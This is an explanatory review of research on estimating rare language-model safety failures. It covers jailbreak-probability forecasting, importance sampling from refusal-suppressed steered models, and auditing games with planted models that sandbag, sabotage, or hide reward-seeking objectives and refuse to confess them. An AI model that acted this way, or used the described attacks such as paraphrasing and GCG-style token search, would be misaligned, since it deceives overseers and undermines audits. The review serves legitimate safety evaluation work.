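If a model has no failures in 1,000 test queries, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate. This bound is loose partly because each query is recorded only as a pass or a failure. A model that refused a query once might fail on it once in 100 tries or once in a billion, and measuring that probability shows how close the model came to failing. Several research groups have used such measurements to estimate failure rates too low to find by counting failures.

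### Extending a line through the worst queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the elicitation probabilities (*p*) of the queries in a small test to forecast how high *p* will be for the worst query in a much larger deployment:

1. Measure *p* for every test query.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A *p* of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and a *p* of 0.5 has a score of 0.37.
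3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share *S* of test queries that score at least as high, which is 1 in 1,000 for the top query out of 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line to log *S* against *ψ* by least squares, and extend it to smaller shares.

The line is log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* reaches. At that score *S* = 1/*n*, so

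−log *n* = *a* · *Q*(*n*) + *b*, and therefore *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*.

The paper's formula has log *n* − *b* instead, which does not follow from the previous step. The forecast score *Q* converts back to a probability as *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Between those two points, −log *p* falls by a factor of 1.5, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries divides −log *p* by 1.5 again.

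| One query in | −log *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 (forecast) |

Here *a* is −5.68 and *b* is −15.58. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for one query in 10,000 would be 0.99.

The same line, read in reverse, gives the share of queries whose *p* is above any threshold. About one in 51,000 would fail at least 10% of the time, and one in 47 million at least half the time. The line also helps to estimate the chance of seeing any failure. Among 100,000 queries, about 100 would have a *p* above 0.01. If each of those 100 gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is 63% or more, although hardly any of them fails reliably.

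The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, those values follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main argument for it is that it fits the data.

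With only ten points, small changes in them affect the forecasts. If the one-in-1,000 query in the example had a *p* of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the two forecasts would rise to 0.11 and 0.29.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment concerned information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the answer's key term. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

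In most of these tests, *p* was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the information. A tester can compute this from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, without sampling responses or using a judge, so checking the forecasts takes little compute. However, *p* doesn't count responses that give the same information in other words.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their baseline, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries and so mostly describes ordinary ones, was too low 72% of the time. For safety, overestimates are preferable to underestimates, though an unbiased method would be too low half the time.

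The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average error fell with more test queries, from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

Forecasts of how many queries exceed a threshold were more accurate. For these, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of the key term, given the words before it in the fixed sentence. The average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of about six), while the baseline was off by a factor of several thousand.

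A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 queries at least 100 times each. Any response containing the key term counted as a failure, so a refusal that mentioned the term would also count. Forecasts of the highest failure rate among 1,000 to 10,000 queries were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When no test query failed half the time but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

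The method also worked on queries that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts beat the baseline on single questions but were only about as accurate as the baseline on scores that combined ten questions. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it has tools.

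Red teams could use the forecasts to decide how to spend their budget. In 223 comparisons, Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a red team with a fixed budget would find a worse query by generating many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were correct 79% of the time.

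None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion deployed ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because the forecasts in the budget experiment tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

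The forecast also needs elicitation probabilities above zero. If every test query gets 500 responses and none is a failure, each measured *p* is zero and its score is minus infinity, so testers can't fit a line. Testers who can't rely on one fixed sentence therefore need a way to measure small probabilities that takes less compute than sampling the same query repeatedly.

### Sampling from a less safe model

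Importance sampling does this by taking responses from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often. Each response *x* then gets a weight to undo the bias:

*w*(*x*) = probability of *x* under the target / probability of *x* under the proposal.

The estimate of *p* is the total weight of the harmful responses divided by the number of all responses sampled.

Suppose the target gives a harmful response to some query once in 10,000 tries. A tester who samples 500 responses from the target has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. If the tester instead samples 500 responses from a proposal that makes every harmful response 2,000 times as likely, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is then about 100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001, the true rate.

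Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the proposal by steering the target. They find the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and partly remove it while the model writes. They can also blend the steered model's token probabilities with the target's, or let the steered model write the opening and the target write the rest. Once the target takes over, each token changes both probabilities in the weight by the same factor, so the later text can't make the weights more uneven.

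One study tested five open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% had produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. With few samples, Llama gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more.

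Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 responses per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses overall, and that they estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. Those counts exclude the responses used to choose the proposal, which came from a tenth of the requests. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

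The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are as low as five in a trillion. A request with a true failure probability of one in 100,000 has a 90% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 ordinary responses, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no failures from the comparison.

### When the weights go wrong

Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single run can be badly wrong if the proposal rarely produces some of the target's harmful responses. Suppose one in 10,000 of the target's responses is a failure, and the failures are of two equally common kinds. The proposal produces the first kind in 20% of its responses and the second in only 0.01%, so each failure of the first kind has a weight of 1/4,000 and each of the second has a weight of 0.5.

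In 500 responses, there is a 95% chance that the second kind never appears, in which case the estimate is about half the true value. In most of the remaining runs it appears once and adds 0.5/500 = 0.001, so the estimate is about ten times the true value.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can occur even when the proposal produces many failures. In the example, the tester would see about 100 harmful responses and have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

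Stronger steering produces more harmful responses, but it also moves the proposal further from the target and makes the weights more uneven, so it isn't always better. Angell and colleagues used a trial sample to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point together, looking for the settings most likely to reproduce the target's own harmful responses. On all five models, the chosen settings gave a lower error than the other steering strengths they tried.

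Other methods don't need an unsafe copy of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the original model and directs more of its samples to partly written responses that look informative. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a random walk through complete responses, favouring those with extreme scores. Its experiments measured the readability of text from a small story-writing model, so they provide little evidence about safety failures.

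### Rare outputs from random inputs

Angell and colleagues fix the query and estimate how often the response is harmful. Research on rare outputs of language models began with the opposite case, a deterministic model and a random input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how likely a random input is to make a model choose a particular next token.

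One set of experiments used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. To get the true probabilities, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Random sampling with that many calls would usually fail to produce the target token even once.

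Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling over inputs. One treats each position separately and raises the probability of tokens that gradients suggest will make the failure more likely. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk adapted from GCG, a jailbreaking method that swaps tokens, so it can find tokens that cause the failure only in combination. They note that any red-teaming method can be turned into an estimator through importance sampling, provided the tester can calculate the importance weights.

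Another method estimates the probability of a target token without searching for an input that produces it. It records the model's activations just before the output on *n* random inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives *n*² artificial records, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 real ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may be false.

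Both kinds of importance sampling were more accurate than recombination, which was more accurate than random sampling. Wu and Hilton still want alternatives to search because some rare outputs are practically impossible to find. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate the hash's probability by treating the outputs as random. A developer would worry about a model with a secret trigger for similar reasons.

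### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Multilevel splitting, an older technique from physics and engineering, breaks a rare event into stages. An event with a probability of one in a million can be reached through six stages, each of which has a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to the model's internal activity, using Wu and Hilton's models and target tokens:

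1. Draw many points from a distribution fitted to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs.
2. Score each point by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest rival.
3. Set a threshold that some of the points pass, record that share, and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors to restore the original number, then move the copies around at random without letting any fall below the threshold.
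5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins. The estimate is the product of the recorded shares.

Searching over text often failed completely on the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. Splitting gave zero estimates less often. Recombination also avoided them, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

The best method depended on how the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates. When it penalised them about equally, splitting had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more, recombination did best because it tended to overestimate. A developer might reasonably prefer that bias when deciding whether to release a model, but perhaps not when deciding which of many alarms to investigate.

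Parulekar and Liu also found a problem with Wu and Hilton's earlier comparison, which adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities. Wu and Hilton did this because their scoring rule can't handle an estimate of zero, but a tester facing a real rare failure wouldn't know the true probabilities.

The true probabilities are also uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly 50%. Splitting may also reach points that describe internal activity no text could produce. Neither paper tested a model with more than four layers or a failure longer than one token, so it is unclear whether these methods would work on a chat assistant.

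### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Judge | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many responses per query | Not for a fixed sentence; otherwise yes | A random sample of the queries expected in use |
| Importance sampling over responses (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Yes, for every response | One query at a time |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Weights | No; checks for one token | The exact probability of each input |
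| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activity and the final layer's weights | No; checks for one token | A random sample of inputs |

An outside tester of a commercial model can usually use only the first method, and must sample many responses per query. Developers can use all four methods on their own models, but importance sampling would be harder on a reasoning model. Angell and colleagues tested only models that answer directly, in a single turn. They show that the formula extends to reasoning followed by an answer, but the weight would then be a product of ratios over a much longer text, so it would probably vary more.

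### A change in the queries

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployed queries come from the same source. If the most dangerous kinds of query were ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the worst query among 10,000 in the worked example would have an elicitation probability of 0.13 instead of 0.046. Developers can reduce this problem by drawing test queries from production data.

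Rewording a request can greatly increase the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 0.19 with the worst paraphrase. When they sampled 100 fresh responses to each of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and to 61% of the worst paraphrases. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when someone words the same request differently.

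Estimates for many queries are more useful. If *F* is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. If 1% of test queries are above the threshold, 500 new queries have a 99.3% chance of including at least one that is. Angell and colleagues found that this formula predicted the worst cases well when they estimated *F* from 30% of the paraphrases and tested it on the other 70%. The test was fairly easy because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. Unlike the straight-line forecast, the formula can't predict anything worse than the worst query used to estimate *F*.

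*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of a different kind of failure, severe overuse of computing resources, in 12 models. The estimates also varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

### A judge that errs in the tail

When a judge decides what counts as a failure, these methods estimate the probability that the judge flags a response. If the judge wrongly flags one acceptable response in 1,000, every query will seem to have an elicitation probability of at least about 0.001, however safe the model is. The straight-line forecast is especially vulnerable to these errors because it uses only the ten highest scores. When real failures are rare, those scores are likely to come from queries whose harmless answers the judge wrongly flags.

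False alarms probably also account for some of Llama's 74.0%, because the judge had 10,000 responses per request that it could wrongly flag. Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT's classifier as the judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, most of the StrongREJECT flags that people checked were false alarms, though that study used different attacks and a lower cutoff.

Importance sampling makes the judge's false positives easier to find. In the example with two kinds of failure, a single response could supply about 95% of the estimate, so a tester could read the few flagged responses with the largest weights and remove any that were harmless. Failures that the judge missed would still be absent from the estimate.

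### Attackers who adapt

The forecasts also assume that queries are independent, as if each attacker wrote one without learning from the others. In the worked example, a query that fails 13% of the time turns up about once in 100,000 random draws. An attacker who rewrites a query after seeing it partly succeed may need far fewer attempts, given that 25 paraphrases were enough to raise Phi-4's probability by a factor of 200,000. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt, and leave the effect of adaptation for later work.

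## Controlled tests on models with planted failures

Kaur's formula for adaptive campaigns needs two rates: how often a procedure finds a failure that is there, and how often it raises a false alarm on an acceptable model. Natural failures can't supply these rates, because nobody knows how many of them a test missed. Researchers therefore plant a known failure in a model and count how often testers find it:

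1. A red team trains a model to behave badly in a particular way and checks that it does.
2. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is investigate the model on a fixed budget.
3. A judge compares their findings with the behaviour that the red team planted.

A model with a planted failure is a positive control, like a blood sample that a laboratory knows is infected. Ideally, auditors should also receive some clean models, without knowing which are clean. Researchers usually call the planted models "model organisms" and the exercise an "auditing game".

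### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which stand in for human preferences during training, and then trained it not to admit this objective. Four teams investigated the model blind, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to find it, which was to inspect the output of a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

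Three successes in four attempts give a 95% interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate, so the game showed that an audit can work but gave only a very rough estimate of how often. It also included no models without a planted objective, so it couldn't measure how often a team would report an objective that wasn't there.

Unlike human teams, AI agents can replay a game without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the same game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Four independent runs would already have a 43% chance of including at least one correct answer, so either the agents repeated each other's mistakes or the pooling lost some correct answers. The most useful tools were interpretability tools and a search engine for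 the model's training data, which outside testers would rarely have. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate how well they would perform on new games.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

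An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
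| Chat, plus a helper that has the target write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the openings of many responses | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper probably matters because the agent made poor use of tools by itself. Without a helper, the agent could still request text continuations, but in two thirds of runs it never did. Extra evidence could also mislead the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the agent then wasted its budget investigating them.

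White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activity, did worse overall than the three helper techniques but were valuable in some cases. In one group of models, chat alone exposed a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. The figure was 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity.

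The agent's success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The two groups also differed in how their makers discouraged the models from confessing. A developer who tried a tool only on the easiest group could badly overestimate how well it works on others.

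All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent faced no penalty for wrong guesses. The percentages are therefore detection rates and do not measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

### Adding clean models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models with planted failures and two without. The three models sabotaged work for Anthropic, such as by deleting data or breaking code, but nobody had trained them to conceal it. The team used Petri to run about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher who reviews such results in real audits then had two hours to read them.

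The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each planted saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. The automated audit on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual conversations were usually right, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured them, partly because the clean models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations, which is a better way to find rare failures than comparing averages.

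Auditors did much worse in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) planted a different failure, deliberate underperformance on capability tests, in two of five models. The other three were benign. The red team chose the models and tests to fool the auditors, and gave some of the benign models harmless oddities, such as too many double negatives.

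After 160 person-hours, the auditors had correctly classified only one of the five models. They suspected all three benign models, and the only model they were confident about deploying was a sandbagger. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer could restore a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But benign models sometimes improved as well, and the auditors wrongly cleared the sandbagger they had caught earlier. They finished with two correct classifications out of five. They didn't have time to train every model on every task, and later analysis suggested that doing so would have corrected some of the remaining errors.

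Auditors do better when they know what to look for. Anthropic had another of its agents build a test from a description of a behaviour. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. An agent without such a description found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### What a clean run is worth

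Suppose a procedure finds the planted failure in 9 of 10 runs and raises a false alarm on 1 of 10 clean models. If those rates were exact, a run that found no failure in a new model would multiply the odds that the model lacks it by nine, as in Kaur's example of a good red team. An initial 50% probability that the model has the failure would fall to 10%.

Ten runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. The 95% intervals are 55.5% to 99.7% for the detection rate and 0.3% to 44.5% for the false-alarm rate. At the worst end of each interval, a clean run lowers the odds of a failure by a factor of only 0.555 / 0.445 ≈ 1.2, which leaves the probability of a failure at about 45%.

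That is too pessimistic, since both rates are unlikely to be so bad at once. A fairer figure comes from treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the test, then averaging over the rates that remain plausible after it. The chance that the procedure misses the failure next time is then (1 + 1) / (10 + 2), or one in six. The chance that it passes a clean model is (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or five in six. A clean run therefore cuts the odds of a failure by a factor of five, and the probability falls from 50% to 17%.

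| Results on known models | Shift if the rates are exact | Average over the uncertainty | Pessimistic ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 found, 1 of 10 falsely flagged | 9 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 90 of 100 found, 10 of 100 falsely flagged | 9 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 of 3 found, 0 of 2 falsely flagged (Treutlein and colleagues) | Unlimited | 3.75 | Below 1 |

The last row shows that a perfect score on five models establishes little. At the pessimistic ends of the ranges, the procedure would flag clean models more often than faulty ones, so passing the audit would be slight evidence that a model is faulty. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from the ten models in their trial and final games, which seems right.

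Repeated runs also provide less evidence when the rates are uncertain. If the rates are estimated from ten runs of each kind, two independent clean runs would shift the odds only about 18-fold after averaging over that uncertainty, compared with 81-fold if the rates were exact.

It also matters whether the ten runs used ten planted failures or the same one ten times. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. A tester who used only that behaviour as a control would estimate the procedure's detection rate at 94%. But the same procedure found the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on one group of models, and at that rate four runs would have a 23% chance of finding it at least once.

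A positive result also needs careful interpretation. If one model in 100 has the failure, a procedure that detects 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would flag about 11 clean models for every faulty one.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

These calculations assume that the procedure would find a natural failure about as often as a planted one. There are good reasons to doubt this, though some suggest that natural failures are easier to find and others suggest that they are harder.

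Planted failures may be easier to find because the training behind them is narrow. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the resulting changes are concentrated in a model's weights, so that comparing the model with its original version can isolate the behaviour. A failure that emerged gradually from ordinary training might not produce such concentrated changes. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in AuditBench.

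Szablewski and colleagues tested the idea on 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They planted each quirk using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If a quirk was easier to detect in some of these models than in others, the main reason is therefore unlikely to be that those models showed it more often. Sheshadri and colleagues did not control for this in AuditBench.

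Large differences remained. The most realistic method built the quirk into the model's original preference-training data instead of adding a separate round of training afterwards. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk in these models 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models. This supports the objection, at least for white-box tools. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and the rankings of the other methods varied by quirk. Mixing in unrelated data, which also makes the training more realistic, made detection harder in some cases and easier in others.

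Planting a failure can also damage a model, which may make an audit harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 released models that each followed a hidden rule. The models averaged 85.7% of the original model's score on a test of chat quality. One model, trained to reply only "yes" or "no", gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, so an auditor lost a source of evidence.

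Wang and colleagues then built 163 models with biases in medical reasoning and had an agent audit them. A white-box tool revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, but they make it unlikely that a single correction could convert a detection rate for planted failures into one for natural failures.

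The red team's intentions also matter. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform and tried to defeat the auditors, much as a malicious developer would. They think such models may be harder to detect than ones that went wrong by accident. They also warn that their success in restoring full performance may not carry over to a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

These researchers mainly respond by varying the planted models. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that nobody knows which kind best resembles a future model's failures, so a tool should have to work on many kinds. Szablewski and colleagues would also match how strongly the models show the behaviour, while Wang and colleagues would check each model for damage before using it. Anthropic's red-teaming agent also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, but nobody knows how many others it missed,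 so those findings can't give a detection rate.

Planted failures can vary in this way without being rare. Treutlein and colleagues' audit did catch saboteurs that committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of responses on one set of coding tasks. If a failure appeared in 1% of the audit's 2,100 conversations, the auditors would have about 21 examples to find. If it appeared in one in 10,000, they would have only a 19% chance of getting even one example, however carefully they read. To measure how well auditors detect failures that rare, the red team would have to plant one that is equally rare.

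## Studies of human testers and annotators

When researchers plant a failure in a model, they know what the auditors should find. With an ordinary model, testers and annotators have to decide for themselves what counts as a failure, and they often disagree. Their disagreement also affects automated tests, because researchers usually measure an automated judge's errors against human labels.

### 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers

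For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The crowdworkers attacked Anthropic models of 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, some with safety measures and some without.

Ganguli and colleagues told workers to hold an open-ended conversation and "make the AI behave badly". Workers wrote a short plan, kept to one topic and avoided obvious profanity. At each turn the model offered two responses, and the worker picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so each worker used their own standard for what counted as a failure.

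Workers rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4, and on average they reported success about 35% of the time. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 attacks on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.32 for the attacker and reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when only ratings of 3 or 4 counted as success, and to 0.55 without the attacker's own rating. Even at 0.55, the reviewers still disagreed a lot about whether an attack had worked.

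One of the main results also depended on the choice of measure. Larger models were not clearly harder to break according to the workers' ratings, but among models trained with RLHF, the larger ones were harder to break when scored by a preference model that had learned from earlier attacks. Anthropic had trained those models to score well with that same preference model, so its scores may exaggerate the improvement.

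The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers wrote 80% of them. Most workers earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by filling in a template such as "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". No worker asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. The researchers' own informal testing uncovered role-play attacks that were missing from the dataset. Only 115 workers completed a demographic survey. About two thirds of them had a college degree, twice the share in the US population, and none was under 25.

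### How practitioners choose data and criteria

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and only three worked in industry. The findings therefore describe academic research better than the work of red teams inside AI companies, which is often confidential.

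Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets. Some used what was available at the time, while others wanted to compare their results with earlier papers. They usually adopted the dataset's definition of harm, though one participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Another, who drew on AdvBench, preferred requests for illegal advice to requests for fake news about celebrities, which he thought were less serious.

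People who built their own datasets made similar choices. One team studying stigma asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. These choices are often defensible, but a reader who sees only the final attack success rate will not know about them.

Twenty of the participants thought of red teaming as exploring an enormous space of possible prompts. They then had to label each result a success or a failure. One researcher could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Others struggled to label responses that began with a refusal but then gave harmful information. A success or failure label does not record why the participant was uncertain.

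The interviewers identify three things that this process tends to leave out:

- Practitioners often ignore the context of use, such as the product and the local law.
- They seldom test longer conversations, and 19 of the 22 worked on single requests.
- They rarely specify who might be harmed, so a response to a child and a response to an adult get the same label.

This is partly because of scale, as one participant had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, too many for people to read. Eight participants used some human evaluation, but most of the 22 had no particular criterion for choosing annotators. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computing, although one said that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

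### One conversation, 104 opinions

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to show how opinion is distributed. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 US raters of varied age, gender and ethnicity each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke an early Google chatbot. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

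The remaining 104 raters labelled conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time. Trust and safety experts at Google also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%. Using the experts' labels instead of the crowd's would therefore raise the measured failure rate by 26 percentage points.

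Expert labels are closer to what a developer needs when the failure criterion is its own policy, because the experts write the rating guidelines. Crowd labels are more informative about what the public finds harmful. The gap between expert and crowd labels is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, since Aroyo and colleagues chose adversarial conversations and balanced the sample between safe and unsafe labels.

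By one measure, Latino raters agreed with each other more than raters in other ethnic groups did, but white raters agreed most by two other measures. Raters within every group also disagreed, so demographic group is a poor guide to an individual rater's verdict.

Two panels can report the same failure rate while disagreeing about which responses failed. If each flags 50 of 1,000 responses, both report 5%, even if they flag none of the same responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that annotator pools disagree considerably on individual items, but that small leaderboards hide this disagreement.

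### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Some of the disagreement in DICES must be error. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict unsafe. A rater with an independent 1% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each question would call about 15% of acceptable conversations unsafe.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used the same data to find out why raters disagree. They distinguish mistakes in carrying out the task, instructions that people can read in more than one way, and differences in values. Asking raters to explain themselves is expensive and not always reliable, so they inferred each rater's rules from the labels:

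1. A language model lists what is present in each conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject by the chatbot.
2. A program finds simple combinations of these features that predict when a rater says "unsafe".
3. The researchers compare those rules with rules learned in the same way from the expert labels.

Some raters mistakenly called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot's response was fine. Their task was to rate the response. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both acceptable, but the instructions were unclear about both.

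The differences between groups are harder to interpret. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Most millennial raters called this unsafe, but older raters were more likely to accept it. Each group's label was the majority vote of a few dozen people, so a couple of votes could reverse a close result. Comparing people grouped in several ways across 350 conversations will also produce some differences by chance.

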